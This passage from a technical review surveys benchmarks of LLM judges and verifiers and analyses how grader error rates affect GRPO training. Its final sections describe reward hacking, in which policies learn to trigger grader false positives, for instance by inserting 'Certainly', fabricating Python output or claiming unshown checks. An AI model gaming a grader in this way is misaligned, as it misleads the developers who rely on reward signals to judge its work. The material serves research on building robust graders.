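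In both hard sets, most of the answers on which models disagreed were wrong, and both teams suspect that model judges lean towards accepting answers. GPT-4o seems to be an exception on the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, where the same method gives it an FNR of about 55% and an FPR of about 5%. Whether a judge is lenient probably depends on the model and the prompt.

Most of the other benchmarks use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of good outputs accepted and the share of bad outputs rejected. J is twice this figure minus 1, whatever the class balance. The next table shows the best published scores converted to J. Only one of the benchmarks reports the two error rates separately in its main results.

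| Benchmark | Published measure | FPR and FNR separate? | Best score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | Accuracy | No | 95.9% (gpt-oss-120b) | 0.92 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | Accuracy | No | 87.9% (gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B) | Unknown |
| VerifierBench (Liu and colleagues) | Accuracy and F1 | No | 90.8% (CompassVerifier-32B) | About 0.8 |
| RubricEval, easy | Balanced accuracy | No | 89.9% (Qwen3-235B) | 0.80 |
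| RubricEval, hard | Balanced accuracy | No | 84.8% (o3) | 0.70 |
| RuVerBench, research | Balanced accuracy | No | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.89 |
| RuVerBench, coding | Balanced accuracy | No | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) | 0.79 |
| VerifierBench (Yin and colleagues) | 100 × J | Yes | 66.2 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.66 |

The J values share a scale but come from different outputs, so they don't show that judging research reports is easier than judging short answers.

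An average can also hide a verifier's accuracy on the type of answer a developer needs to grade. On the standard VerifyBench, math-verify is right 67.0% of the time overall. It is right on 85.6% of numeric answers but only 51.6% of text answers, which is barely better than guessing.

Specialised verifiers may look better on a benchmark that their own developers built. CompassVerifier-32B, a judge trained by Liu and colleagues, leads GPT-4o by 14 points on their benchmark but is slightly behind GPT-4o on the standard VerifyBench (92.6% to 93.2%). *xVerify* (2025) reports that the larger versions of its trained judge beat every other method tested, including GPT-4o. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version of xVerify is about a point behind GPT-4o on the standard set and 10 points ahead on the hard one.

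The prompt can affect a verifier's score as much as the model does. On VerifyBench-Hard, Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.5% with a prompt by Liu and colleagues and about 63% with the benchmark's own prompt.

### Judging one criterion at a time

Pan and colleagues used models to produce the RubricEval labels. Four models first graded every criterion for a response in one request, and the team dropped the criteria on which all four agreed. The same models then graded the remaining criteria one at a time. If they now agreed, their verdict became a label in the easy set. If they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read their arguments, and if both reached the same verdict, it became a label in the hard set.

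People who checked 160 randomly chosen items agreed with 85% of the labels, so a perfect judge would score only about 85%. The top score on the hard set is 84.8%, achieved by o3, which helped set the hard labels, so its judgments may contain the same errors.

GPT-4o scores 84.4% on the easy set but 56.0% on the hard set, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 55.7%. Label errors don't explain these low scores. Even if 15% of the hard set's labels are wrong and these errors are independent of GPT-4o's, its true score there is only about 59%. But the hard set contains only criteria on which four strong models disagreed, so the same judge will do much better on ordinary criteria.

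RubricEval also shows which criteria a hybrid grader should move from the judge to code. GPT-4o was right on 79.0% of criteria about style and tone but only 61.3% of criteria about the order of items, which code can often check.

RuVerBench's labels are more reliable. Hired annotators and an internal team each labelled all 2,458 items without seeing the other's verdicts. They agreed on 90.4% (κ = 0.81) and then rechecked every disagreement. Against the final labels, the two groups average 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding sessions, and the best judges score about the same. The comparison slightly favours the human groups, because any mistake both groups made counts as correct in the final labels.

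In the coding half of the benchmark, 698 of the 843 criteria should pass and only 145, spread over four categories, should fail. The tool use category has about 92 criteria. If 17% of them should fail, as in the coding half overall, one extra false positive lowers a judge's score in that category by about 3 points. Small gaps between judges in the coding half therefore mean little.

GPT-5.4 tends to be too strict on coding sessions, where it treats optional steps as required, and too permissive on research reports, where it accepts partial reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro is too permissive on both halves.

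Peng and colleagues call the 16.1% overlap between the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on research reports surprisingly low. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of the errors made by either judge, three independent judges with these error rates would overlap by only about 4%. The errors are therefore clearly correlated, though a panel of these judges would still correct some of them.

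### The effects of batching, prompts and voting

Developers can save money by putting several criteria in one request, but Pan and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning, it scored 82.2% with one criterion per request and 70.4% with the whole checklist at once. Without the reasoning, both scores were 7 points lower.

The comparison is biased towards separate requests, though. The team kept only criteria on which models had disagreed when grading a whole checklist, and the easy labels came from grading one criterion at a time. RuVerBench doesn't have this problem. On research reports, batching had small, mixed effects, from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding sessions, which average 49,000 tokens, every judge did worse with four or five criteria per request, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five.

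Peng and colleagues ran these tests on a fifth of the benchmark, so the coding part had about 170 criteria, of which perhaps 30 should fail. One extra false positive on tool use could move the overall score by about 3 points. This makes effects of 2 or 3 points unreliable, but not losses of 20 or 30 points.

Prompt wording had large effects that differed between judges. Telling the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

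Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped most judges a little. Most of the gain came within three to five votes. On coding sessions, five votes added 4.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, while on research reports the gains stayed near 1 point.

Voting can also make a judge worse. If the judge gives the right verdict on a criterion 80% of the time, a majority of nine votes is right 98% of the time, but if the judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right only 10% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and its score fell by 3.6 points with nine votes.

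### Instructions and checkers written by models

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIFBench, a benchmark built to test a hybrid grader called NSVIF. VIFBench has 820 instruction-output pairs, each with a verdict on the whole output and labels for the constraints it violates.

NSVIF uses a language model to list the constraints in an instruction and write a logical formula that combines them. It writes code to check constraints such as a required keyword, uses a judge to check constraints such as tone, and then evaluates the formula. If the code still fails after several repairs, the judge checks that constraint instead. Su and colleagues report that NSVIF clearly outperforms judges alone.

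A grader like this can make a mistake before the checker or the judge runs. For example, an instruction might ask for bullet points only if there are more than three items, but the model writes a formula that always requires them. The code correctly finds no bullet points in a two-item answer, so the grader rejects an answer that followed the instruction. A developer who scored only the code and the judge would miss this error, but labels on whole outputs would reveal it.

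Yin and colleagues directly test how well models write checkers. A model gets the instruction and environment for a task and writes a program that accepts or rejects solutions. They then run the program on hidden cases, which include a reference solution, valid alternatives, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool a checker.

All 19 models wrote checkers that were much better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones, for a score of 62.1. Their FNR is therefore about 33% and their FPR at most 5.4%, since the benchmark gives no credit when a checker crashes. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for repair tests that language models wrote, 61.9% of which were defective and rejected the reference solution.

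Running each checker on one complete, correct solution would catch most of these failures. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. One of Astra's checkers rejected all nine valid solutions to a credit-card task because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless query. Testing it on a correct solution that used the query would have exposed the fault.

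The low FPRs can also be misleading. On tasks that depend on the state of an environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers accepted none of the attacks, but they also accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. Scores also depended on the software around the model. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 12 points when it worked in Claude Code instead of the common set-up, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 27 points in Codex.

The labels in this benchmark come from how the team built each case, not from expert review. The team compared the labels with the results of the original benchmarks' checkers and resolved disagreements by checking the task's requirements. It excluded 45 of the 267 tasks because their original checkers were faulty, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In 35 of those 37, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. A developer who reuses a public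 benchmark's checker should therefore measure its false positive rate first.

### What a benchmark score predicts about training

Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems five times, each time with a different verifier as the reward, and tested each resulting model on three other sets of maths problems. The verifiers with the best VerifyBench scores, gpt-oss-20b (94.8%) and Qwen3-4B (92.0%), produced clear gains. The other three were Qwen3-1.7B (81.1%), math-verify (67.0%) and Llama-3.2-3B (61.0%). They conclude that verifiers with weak scores "may even degrade" the model being trained.

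Five verifiers are too few to establish a pass mark, and none of them scored between 81% and 92%, where one might seem to lie. The overall scores also include multiple-choice and text answers, which matter less for training on maths. On numbers and expressions alone, math-verify scores 80.6%, about the same as Qwen3-1.7B (82.1%).

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a 4-billion-parameter base model. The table shows each verifier's accuracy on the group's own benchmark and the trained policy's scores on two maths tests.

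| Verifier used as reward | VerifierBench accuracy | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 83.3 | 21.2 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 82.2 | 21.2 |
| Tencent's verifier, Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 78.5% | 80.5 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 81.2 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 81.6 | 19.6 |

The best and worst verifiers are 27 points apart in accuracy, but their policies are only 1.7 points apart on MATH500. Among the three least accurate verifiers, the order of the policies' MATH500 scores is the reverse of the order of verifier accuracy. With one score per verifier, some of these small differences may be noise.

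The likely explanation is how the team built the benchmark. They started with more than 1.3 million responses and removed those on which several models agreed, so the 2,817 that remain are mostly hard cases. If 2% of the outputs in training are that hard, and the verifiers do equally well on the rest, a 27-point gap on the hard ones is only about half a point overall. The team also used Qwen2.5-32B to help select these cases, which probably lowered its score.

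The standard VerifyBench fits the training results better. On it, the two CompassVerifiers and Tencent's verifier score within about 2 points of one another, and math-verify scores far lower. The policy trained with math-verify scored 63.1 on MATH500, at least 17 points below the policies trained with the other verifiers. Huang and colleagues found a much smaller penalty for using a rule-based checker alone, so the size of the penalty depends on the model and the training data.

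A standard set seems useful for ruling out bad verifiers, while a hard set helps find the remaining faults in those that pass. Neither is enough to choose between two good verifiers, because a policy may learn to exploit the more accurate one, as Huang and colleagues found.

### Building a small set that scores the whole grader

Most of these benchmarks score one component at a time on fixed outputs. VIFBench comes closest to scoring a whole hybrid grader. None of the others reports error rates against expert labels for a checker, a judge and the two combined.

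For short answers, a developer can fill part of this gap without new labels. Yan and colleagues ran math-verify and the judges on the same human-labelled answers, so a developer can rerun a checker and a judge on that set, count the four combinations of verdicts, and calculate the error rates of a gate and a fallback.

For longer work such as the reports in the running example, the developer needs a new set with two parts. The error rates come from one part, a stratified random sample of the policy's own outputs, like the 348 reports described earlier.

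The other part contains constructed cases for finding faults, and the developer should score it separately. Following Yin and colleagues, it could cover 20 tasks, with ten cases for each:

- one reference solution
- three valid alternatives that reach the goal in a different way
- four ordinary errors, such as a wrong period or an unsupported claim
- two attempts to fool the grader, such as a report that praises its own rigour.

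An expert should confirm all 200 labels. The developer can then test the set with three trivial graders. One that accepts everything and one that rejects everything should each have a J of 0. One that accepts only the reference solutions should accept 20 of the 80 good cases, for an FNR of 75%. If its FNR is much lower, the valid alternatives are too similar to the reference.

RuVerBench's 2,458 labels took about 500 hours of skilled work, or 12 minutes per criterion, including both independent labels and the review of disagreements. At that rate, labeling one criterion on each of 348 outputs would take about 70 hours. Further criteria should take less time, because the experts will have already read the outputs.

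A developer should also keep some of the cases that public benchmarks remove. RuVerBench dropped about 6% of its source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and RubricEval dropped every criterion on which its two final judges disagreed. Dropping these criteria makes the labels cleaner, but a grader in use still has to score such criteria. Experts can give these cases the "cannot tell" label described earlier.

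## Which error rates matter when errors are random

When a developer trains a policy on a grader's score, false positives and false negatives can do very different amounts of harm. The harm from each depends on how the training algorithm turns scores into updates and on whether the policy can learn to cause the errors. The simplest case is an error that occurs at random, so the policy can neither trigger nor avoid it.

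### How group-relative training uses the score

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of the group-based reinforcement learning described in the first section. A group often has 8 or 16 outputs, and the reward is often 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's *advantage*, which determines how much more or less likely the algorithm makes that output.

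If r_i is the reward of output *i*, r̄ is the group's average and *s* is its standard deviation, then

advantage_i = (r_i − r̄) / s.

Suppose the grader accepts two of eight reports. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted report has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one has −0.58. Only differences in reward within a group affect training, so if the grader accepts all eight reports or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

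### What random errors do to the advantages

An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the output is truly good. For example, a checker makes random errors if a faulty disk stops it from loading 5% of files. If it rejects every file with a decimal comma, its errors are not random, because they depend on the number format, and the policy can learn to write decimal points instead.

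Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how random errors change the advantages. Let *b* be the share of the policy's outputs for a prompt that are bad. The grader accepts a share *q* of all outputs:

q = (1 − b)(1 − FNR) + b·FPR = 1 − FNR − J·b.

Rewards of 0 and 1 with an average of *q* have a standard deviation of

σ = √(q(1 − q)).

A good output earns an average reward of 1 − FNR. Subtracting *q* and dividing by σ gives its average advantage, and the same steps work for a bad output, whose average reward is the FPR:

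good output: J·b/σ

bad output: −J·(1 − b)/σ.

The gap between the two is J/σ. A larger gap means that each update favours good outputs over bad ones more strongly. In the same model, the share of bad outputs falls at a speed proportional to (J/σ)·b²(1 − b)². The second factor doesn't depend on the grader, so for two graders used on the same policy, this speed differs only because of J/σ.

Since σ is always positive, the sign of J determines the direction of training:

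- If J is above 0, the policy produces fewer and fewer bad outputs.
- If J is 0, the updates are noise and the policy doesn't improve.
- If J is below 0, the policy gets worse.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the speed of learning but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. This estimate is right when half the outputs are bad and the two error rates are equal. But if 90% of the outputs are bad, a grader with an FPR and FNR of 25% each has a gap of 1.09, compared with 3.33 for a perfect grader, so learning takes about three times as many steps.

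The conclusion about the endpoint also requires the policy to produce a good output occasionally, because the algorithm can't reinforce something that never appears. The conclusion fails if the developer adds a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model. Training then settles where the push from the rewards balances the penalty, so a weaker push means a worse final policy.

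GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt, so J matters on each prompt, and a grader with a positive J overall can have a negative J on some prompts. Suppose the answer key for one question has 17 when the correct answer is 12. The checker rejects every correct answer and accepts every 17, so J is negative for that question if the policy ever answers 17.

### Which error costs more depends on the base rate

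J weights false positives and false negatives equally, but σ doesn't. A grader with an FNR of 60% and an FPR of 10% has a J of 0.3, and so does one with the rates swapped.

| | 90% of outputs bad | 10% of outputs bad |
|---|---|---|
| FNR 60%, FPR 10% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| FNR 10%, FPR 60% | 0.62 | 0.89 |

These values of J/σ are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments. They show that the error rate should be lower on the more common kind of output. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 outputs are bad. The grader with the low FPR accepts 40 good outputs and 90 bad ones, so 31% of its rewards go to good work. The grader with the low FNR accepts 90 good outputs and 540 bad ones, so 14% of its rewards do. If 900 of the outputs are good instead, the grader with the low FNR gives more informative rejections, because a larger share of them go to bad outputs.

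The gate and the fallback from the running example differ in the same way. The gate has an FPR of 15% and an FNR of 14.5%, and the fallback has an FPR of 35% and an FNR of 0.5%. When 90% of outputs are bad, J/σ is 1.70 for the gate and 1.31 for the fallback, and when 10% are bad, it is 1.71 for the gate and 2.54 for the fallback. The two graders have equal J/σ when about 45% of outputs are bad. This suggests using a gate while the policy usually fails and a fallback once it usually succeeds.

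However, the formula assumes a group so large that its average and standard deviation equal their expected values. For a finite group, the gap is J·E[s]/σ², where E[s] is the average standard deviation of the rewards within a group. The next table compares the two calculations.

| | 90% bad, very large group | 90% bad, groups of 8 | 10% bad, very large group | 10% bad, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
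| Gate | 1.70 | 1.46 | 1.71 | 1.47 |
| Fallback | 1.31 | 1.21 | 2.54 | 1.56 |

When 10% of outputs are bad, using groups of eight removes most of the fallback's lead. The fallback accepts 93% of outputs, so it accepts all eight in 56% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. A lead of 1.56 to 1.47 is too small to justify switching graders, especially if the policy might learn to exploit the fallback's higher false positive rate.

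The asymmetry comes entirely from dividing by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits this division. With it, the gap is proportional to J, so the gate (J = 0.705) beats the fallback (J = 0.645) at every base rate.

All these calculations assume that errors on different outputs are independent, that the FPR and FNR stay the same as the policy improves, and that each update is small. They also require the base rate for each individual prompt, because a policy that writes sound reports 40% of the time overall may get nearly everything right on some prompts and nearly everything wrong on others. A developer could measure the base rate separately for easy and hard prompts and calculate J/σ for each group.

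### An experiment with controlled error rates

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to write Python programs. They checked each program with unit tests and changed some verdicts at random to produce a chosen FPR and FNR. They used groups of eight outputs, no KL penalty and 10,239 training problems. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the policy solved on its first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

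| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The policy improves when J is positive, barely changes when J is 0 and collapses when J is negative. The collapse is much larger than expected from a J of −0.1. Rad and colleagues think one cause may be that a declining policy writes longer answers, which exceed the length limit and receive a reward of zero. This adds false negatives and lowers J further.

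At a J of 0.3, the policy trained with the grader that made only false negatives gained 3.2 points over the untrained model, compared with 1.8 points for the grader that made only false positives. The asymmetry calculation gives the same order. If 87.2% of outputs are bad on every prompt, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, the gaps are 0.75 and 0.60. The measured difference is only 1.4 points, or about eight problems, so it is modest evidence for the theory.

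Rad and colleagues instead explain the difference with their model's prediction of how quickly the last bad outputs disappear late in training. After *t* steps, the share of bad outputs shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the grader has no false negatives, and only in proportion to 1/t if it has some. They say that the experiment supports this, but the model predicts that bad outputs will disappear faster with the grader that did worse. The policies solved at most 21% of the held-out problems, so the late phase is probably irrelevant here. Their advice that false positives are "especially dangerous" is therefore well founded for a policy that usually fails, but for purely random errors it doesn't follow for one that usually succeeds.

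The runs were also too short to show whether policies trained with noisy graders and those trained with perfect graders eventually reach the same accuracy. Their accuracies still differed after 1,410 steps.

### Why studies disagree about how much noise is harmful

Several other teams have trained policies with deliberately corrupted rewards, and their conclusions range from "good enough" to "destructive". They disagree largely because they corrupted the rewards in different ways.

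In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, with groups of 16 outputs. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed all the unit-test results for the whole group with a fixed probability. The next table gives the average score, meaning the share of unit tests passed, on 90 held-out problems near the end of training.

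| Share of groups reversed | Average score | Difference from clean training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 points (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 points (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 points (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 points (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 points (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Reversing 20% of groups had little visible effect, although the interval includes a loss of almost 3 points. Plesner and colleagues caution that the results don't establish a general tolerance threshold. The policy also received a fixed penalty for failing to produce a code block, which they never corrupted, so it kept learning the right format even when the test results were useless.

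Reversing individual outputs lowered the score more than reversing whole groups. With 10% of individual outputs reversed, the best score during training was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when 10% of whole groups were reversed and 0.900 for clean training. Only two runs used individual reversals, but another model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern.

Under the advantage formula, the effect of noise depends on whether it reverses the grades of whole groups or of individual outputs. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it, so reversing 10% of groups multiplies the average gap by 1 − 2 × 0.10, or 0.8. If 90% of outputs are bad, the gap falls from 3.33 to 2.67. Reversing the grades of 10% of individual outputs also gives a J of 0.8, but it increases σ, so the gap falls further, to 2.08.

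In a group of 16 correct programs, reversing every verdict gives all 16 the same reward, so the group has no effect on the update. Reversing verdicts independently leaves at least one program with the wrong verdict 81% of the time. If exactly one program has the wrong verdict, its advantage is −3.87, although it is as good as the others. These errors cancel out on average, but they make each update noisier.

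Real graders probably fall between the two. Xin estimates that errors within a group have a correlation of 0.53, which suggests that a checker's mistakes often affect several outputs for the same prompt. But a real checker usually makes the same mistake every time the prompt comes up, whereas Plesner and colleagues made a new random decision each time. We can therefore learn little from their results about mistakes that persist.

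They also varied the FPR and the FNR separately. The best score was 0.896 with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 50%, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. As they explain in the latest version of the paper, this isn't evidence that false positives are worse, because of how they added the noise. For each group, one random decision determined whether the grader rejected all the good outputs, and another determined whether it accepted all the bad ones. If only one of these happened, every output received the same reward and the policy learned nothing from the group. If both happened, every advantage changed sign. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probabilities of these outcomes, so the experiment can't show whether precision or recall matters more. The difference between the scores is probably due to chance, since each setting had one run.

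Lv and colleagues, whose study Gupta and Joshi summarise, reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the 500 maths problems in MATH-500, compared with 75.9% after clean training. With 50% reversed, Qwen learned nothing, as the theory predicts for a J of 0. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning, so how much noise is tolerable also depends on the policy. Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a separate network's prediction instead of the group's average, which makes their results harder to compare with the GRPO experiments.

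Zhu and Kang reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). According to Gupta and Joshi, the corrupted answer keys contained wrong answers that the model had given. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of corrupted keys rose, and it was down 9.0 points on MATH-500 when all the keys were corrupted.

A wrong answer key does the most damage when it contains an answer the policy already gives. Suppose the key has 17 when the correct answer is 12. If the policy never answers 17, the checker rejects all eight outputs and the policy learns nothing. If it answers 17 twice, those two outputs have an advantage of +1.73 and the correct ones have −0.58, so the update reinforces a mistake. Taking the wrong answers from the model makes such a match much more likely. These errors also aren't random, because the checker accepts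 one particular wrong answer and rejects all the others.

Some keys that look wrong are right, which can make noise seem less harmful than it is. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhu and Kang's finding that 16.4% of a set of labels built from model answers marked wrong were actually correct, because the original key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

The training set-up matters too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which randomly reversing individual rewards lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The set-up included a KL penalty, which can lower the final score. It also left out *clipping*, the usual limit on how much a single update can change the probability of an output. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score of the policy trained on noisy rewards by about 6 points.

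| Study | What the noise does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Changes verdicts on individual outputs (FPR 20%, FNR 10%) | 18.6%, against 20.8% with clean rewards |
| Plesner and colleagues | Reverses 20% of whole groups, decided anew each time | 0.884, against 0.890 |
| Lv and colleagues | Reverses the rewards for 40% of questions | 72.0%, against 75.9% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Reverses individual rewards, without clipping | Losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points |
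| Zhu and Kang | Replaces answer keys with the model's own wrong answers | Loss of 9.0 points with all keys corrupted |

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A policy can often learn despite frequent random errors, but it usually reaches lower accuracy in a fixed amount of training. Errors that consistently reward a particular mistake are worse. A developer who wants to know how noisy a grader can be should measure J for each prompt and check whether the grader repeats the same mistakes.

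### Correcting for false negatives during training

A developer who knows a grader's error rates may be able to correct the training updates for those errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops two such corrections for maths training.

Gupta and Joshi quote error figures from this work for two graders on MATH-500. A rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and a language-model judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. They don't state the denominators. If the false negatives are shares of the correct answers and the false positives are shares of the incorrect ones, J is 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. If both are shares of all answers, the judge is wrong about half the time and its J is at most about 0.04, whatever the base rate.

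The training results fit the higher figure for J better, assuming the percentages describe the judge Cai and colleagues used in training. Three of the four models they trained with a judge alone improved, and models would learn almost nothing from a judge with a J near zero. But the denominators still need checking, because the same paper calls the 38% from *TinyV* a false negative rate, when it is a false omission rate.

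To estimate the checker's FNR during training, Cai and colleagues send a random share of its rejections to TinyV, the small model that Xu and colleagues trained to recover correct answers. They scale up the number TinyV accepts to estimate the total false negatives. They then divide this by the estimated number of correct answers, which is the false negatives plus everything the checker accepted, and average the results over recent steps.

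This works only if nearly everything the checker accepts is correct, which is a reasonable assumption for maths but not for the running example. There, the checker accepts 560 reports and rejects 440. If a small model reviews a random 44 of the rejections and correctly identifies 2 sound reports, the estimated number of false negatives is 20. The estimated FNR is then 20/580, or 3.4%, which is below the true 5% because the denominator includes 180 unsound reports that the checker accepted. The small model's false positives raise the estimate. If it also accepted 2 of the 42 unsound reports in the sample, the estimate would be 40/600, or 6.7%.

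The simplest correction replaces each reward *r* with (r − FPR)/J. With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. On average, good outputs then get 1 and bad outputs get 0, as they would from a perfect grader. But Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same advantages with or without it.

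They therefore skip the normalisation within the group and use the corrected values directly. Their other method needs only the FNR. It gives accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected answers a weight of FNR − 1, so an FNR of 10% gives weights of +0.1 and −0.9. The next table gives the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. "Appeals" means that TinyV's verdicts override the checker's rejections, without the correction.

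| Model | Untrained | Checker | Judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The corrected version did best for all four models, beating the checker alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The judge alone did worse than the checker every time. Appeals without the correction did worse than the checker for three of the four models. This conflicts with the results of Xu et al. and Huang et al., who found gains from adding a judge as a fallback. One possible reason is that only a random share of rejections gets an appeal, so two equally good answers in the same group can receive different rewards.

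The gain may not come from knowing the FNR, because the correction also changes how training treats groups in which every answer gets the same verdict. Ordinary GRPO makes no update from a group of eight rejected answers, while the corrected version makes all eight less likely. In a separate test with a true FNR of 20%, Cai and colleagues gave the method estimates between 10% and 30%, and the results hardly changed. They present this as robustness, but it also suggests that a rough guess would work about as well as an online estimate.

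Their last test used errors that depended on the format of the answer. The FPR was always 20%, while the FNR was 5% for some formats and 45% for others. J was at least 0.35 for every format, so under the theory of random errors the policy should learn slowly. Without a correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B instead fell from 20.3 to 17.6. With the correction based on the FNR, it reached 31.9. A positive J therefore does not guarantee that training will help when the errors depend on something the policy controls.

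## Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Unlike a random error, a *systematic* error depends on a feature of the prompt or the output, such as a format, a phrase or a particular wrong answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid these errors, so the grader's FPR and FNR can change during training even if the grader stays the same.

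Suppose 40 of the 600 unsound reports in the running example claim that the agent double-checked its figures but show no check, and the gate accepts 30 of them. It also accepts 60 of the other 560. Its FPR is 75% on the first kind and 10.7% on the second, or 15% overall. If the policy learns to make this claim in every report, the gate's FPR could climb towards 75%. The FNR usually falls, because the policy learns to avoid whatever the grader wrongly rejects, such as the decimal commas mentioned earlier.

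A false positive is *exploitable* if the policy can learn to produce its trigger. Gupta and Joshi add that the policy must produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Some systematic errors are therefore not exploitable, such as a wrong answer key whose answer the policy never gives.

### An experiment with known triggers

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the researchers could add one fault at a time to a perfect checker and still know the true accuracy at every step. Training lasted 500 steps and used a variant of GRPO with groups of four outputs. The table gives the percentage of new sums that each model solved on a single attempt. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

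| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

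They call the three outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delay, where the policy learned more slowly but ended up close to where it would have with a perfect checker. OLMo with random false negatives fits this description less well, because it was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped.

Even an extreme false negative rate (FNR) only delayed learning. One version of the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so its FNR started near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the sums.

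Systematic false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. By then nearly every output in a group received the same reward, so accuracy levelled off. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero.

The pattern held over three repeated runs and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B. But the experiments used only one arithmetic task, with triggers the researchers chose, and real graders may have several interacting faults.

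### Why a trigger with a low initial FPR can do more harm

Policies rewarded for the trigger word "Certainly" mostly put it in front of an ordinary calculation, while those rewarded for "python" began writing Python code and then made up its output, since they had no way to run it. For the sum above, one of the "python" policies gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

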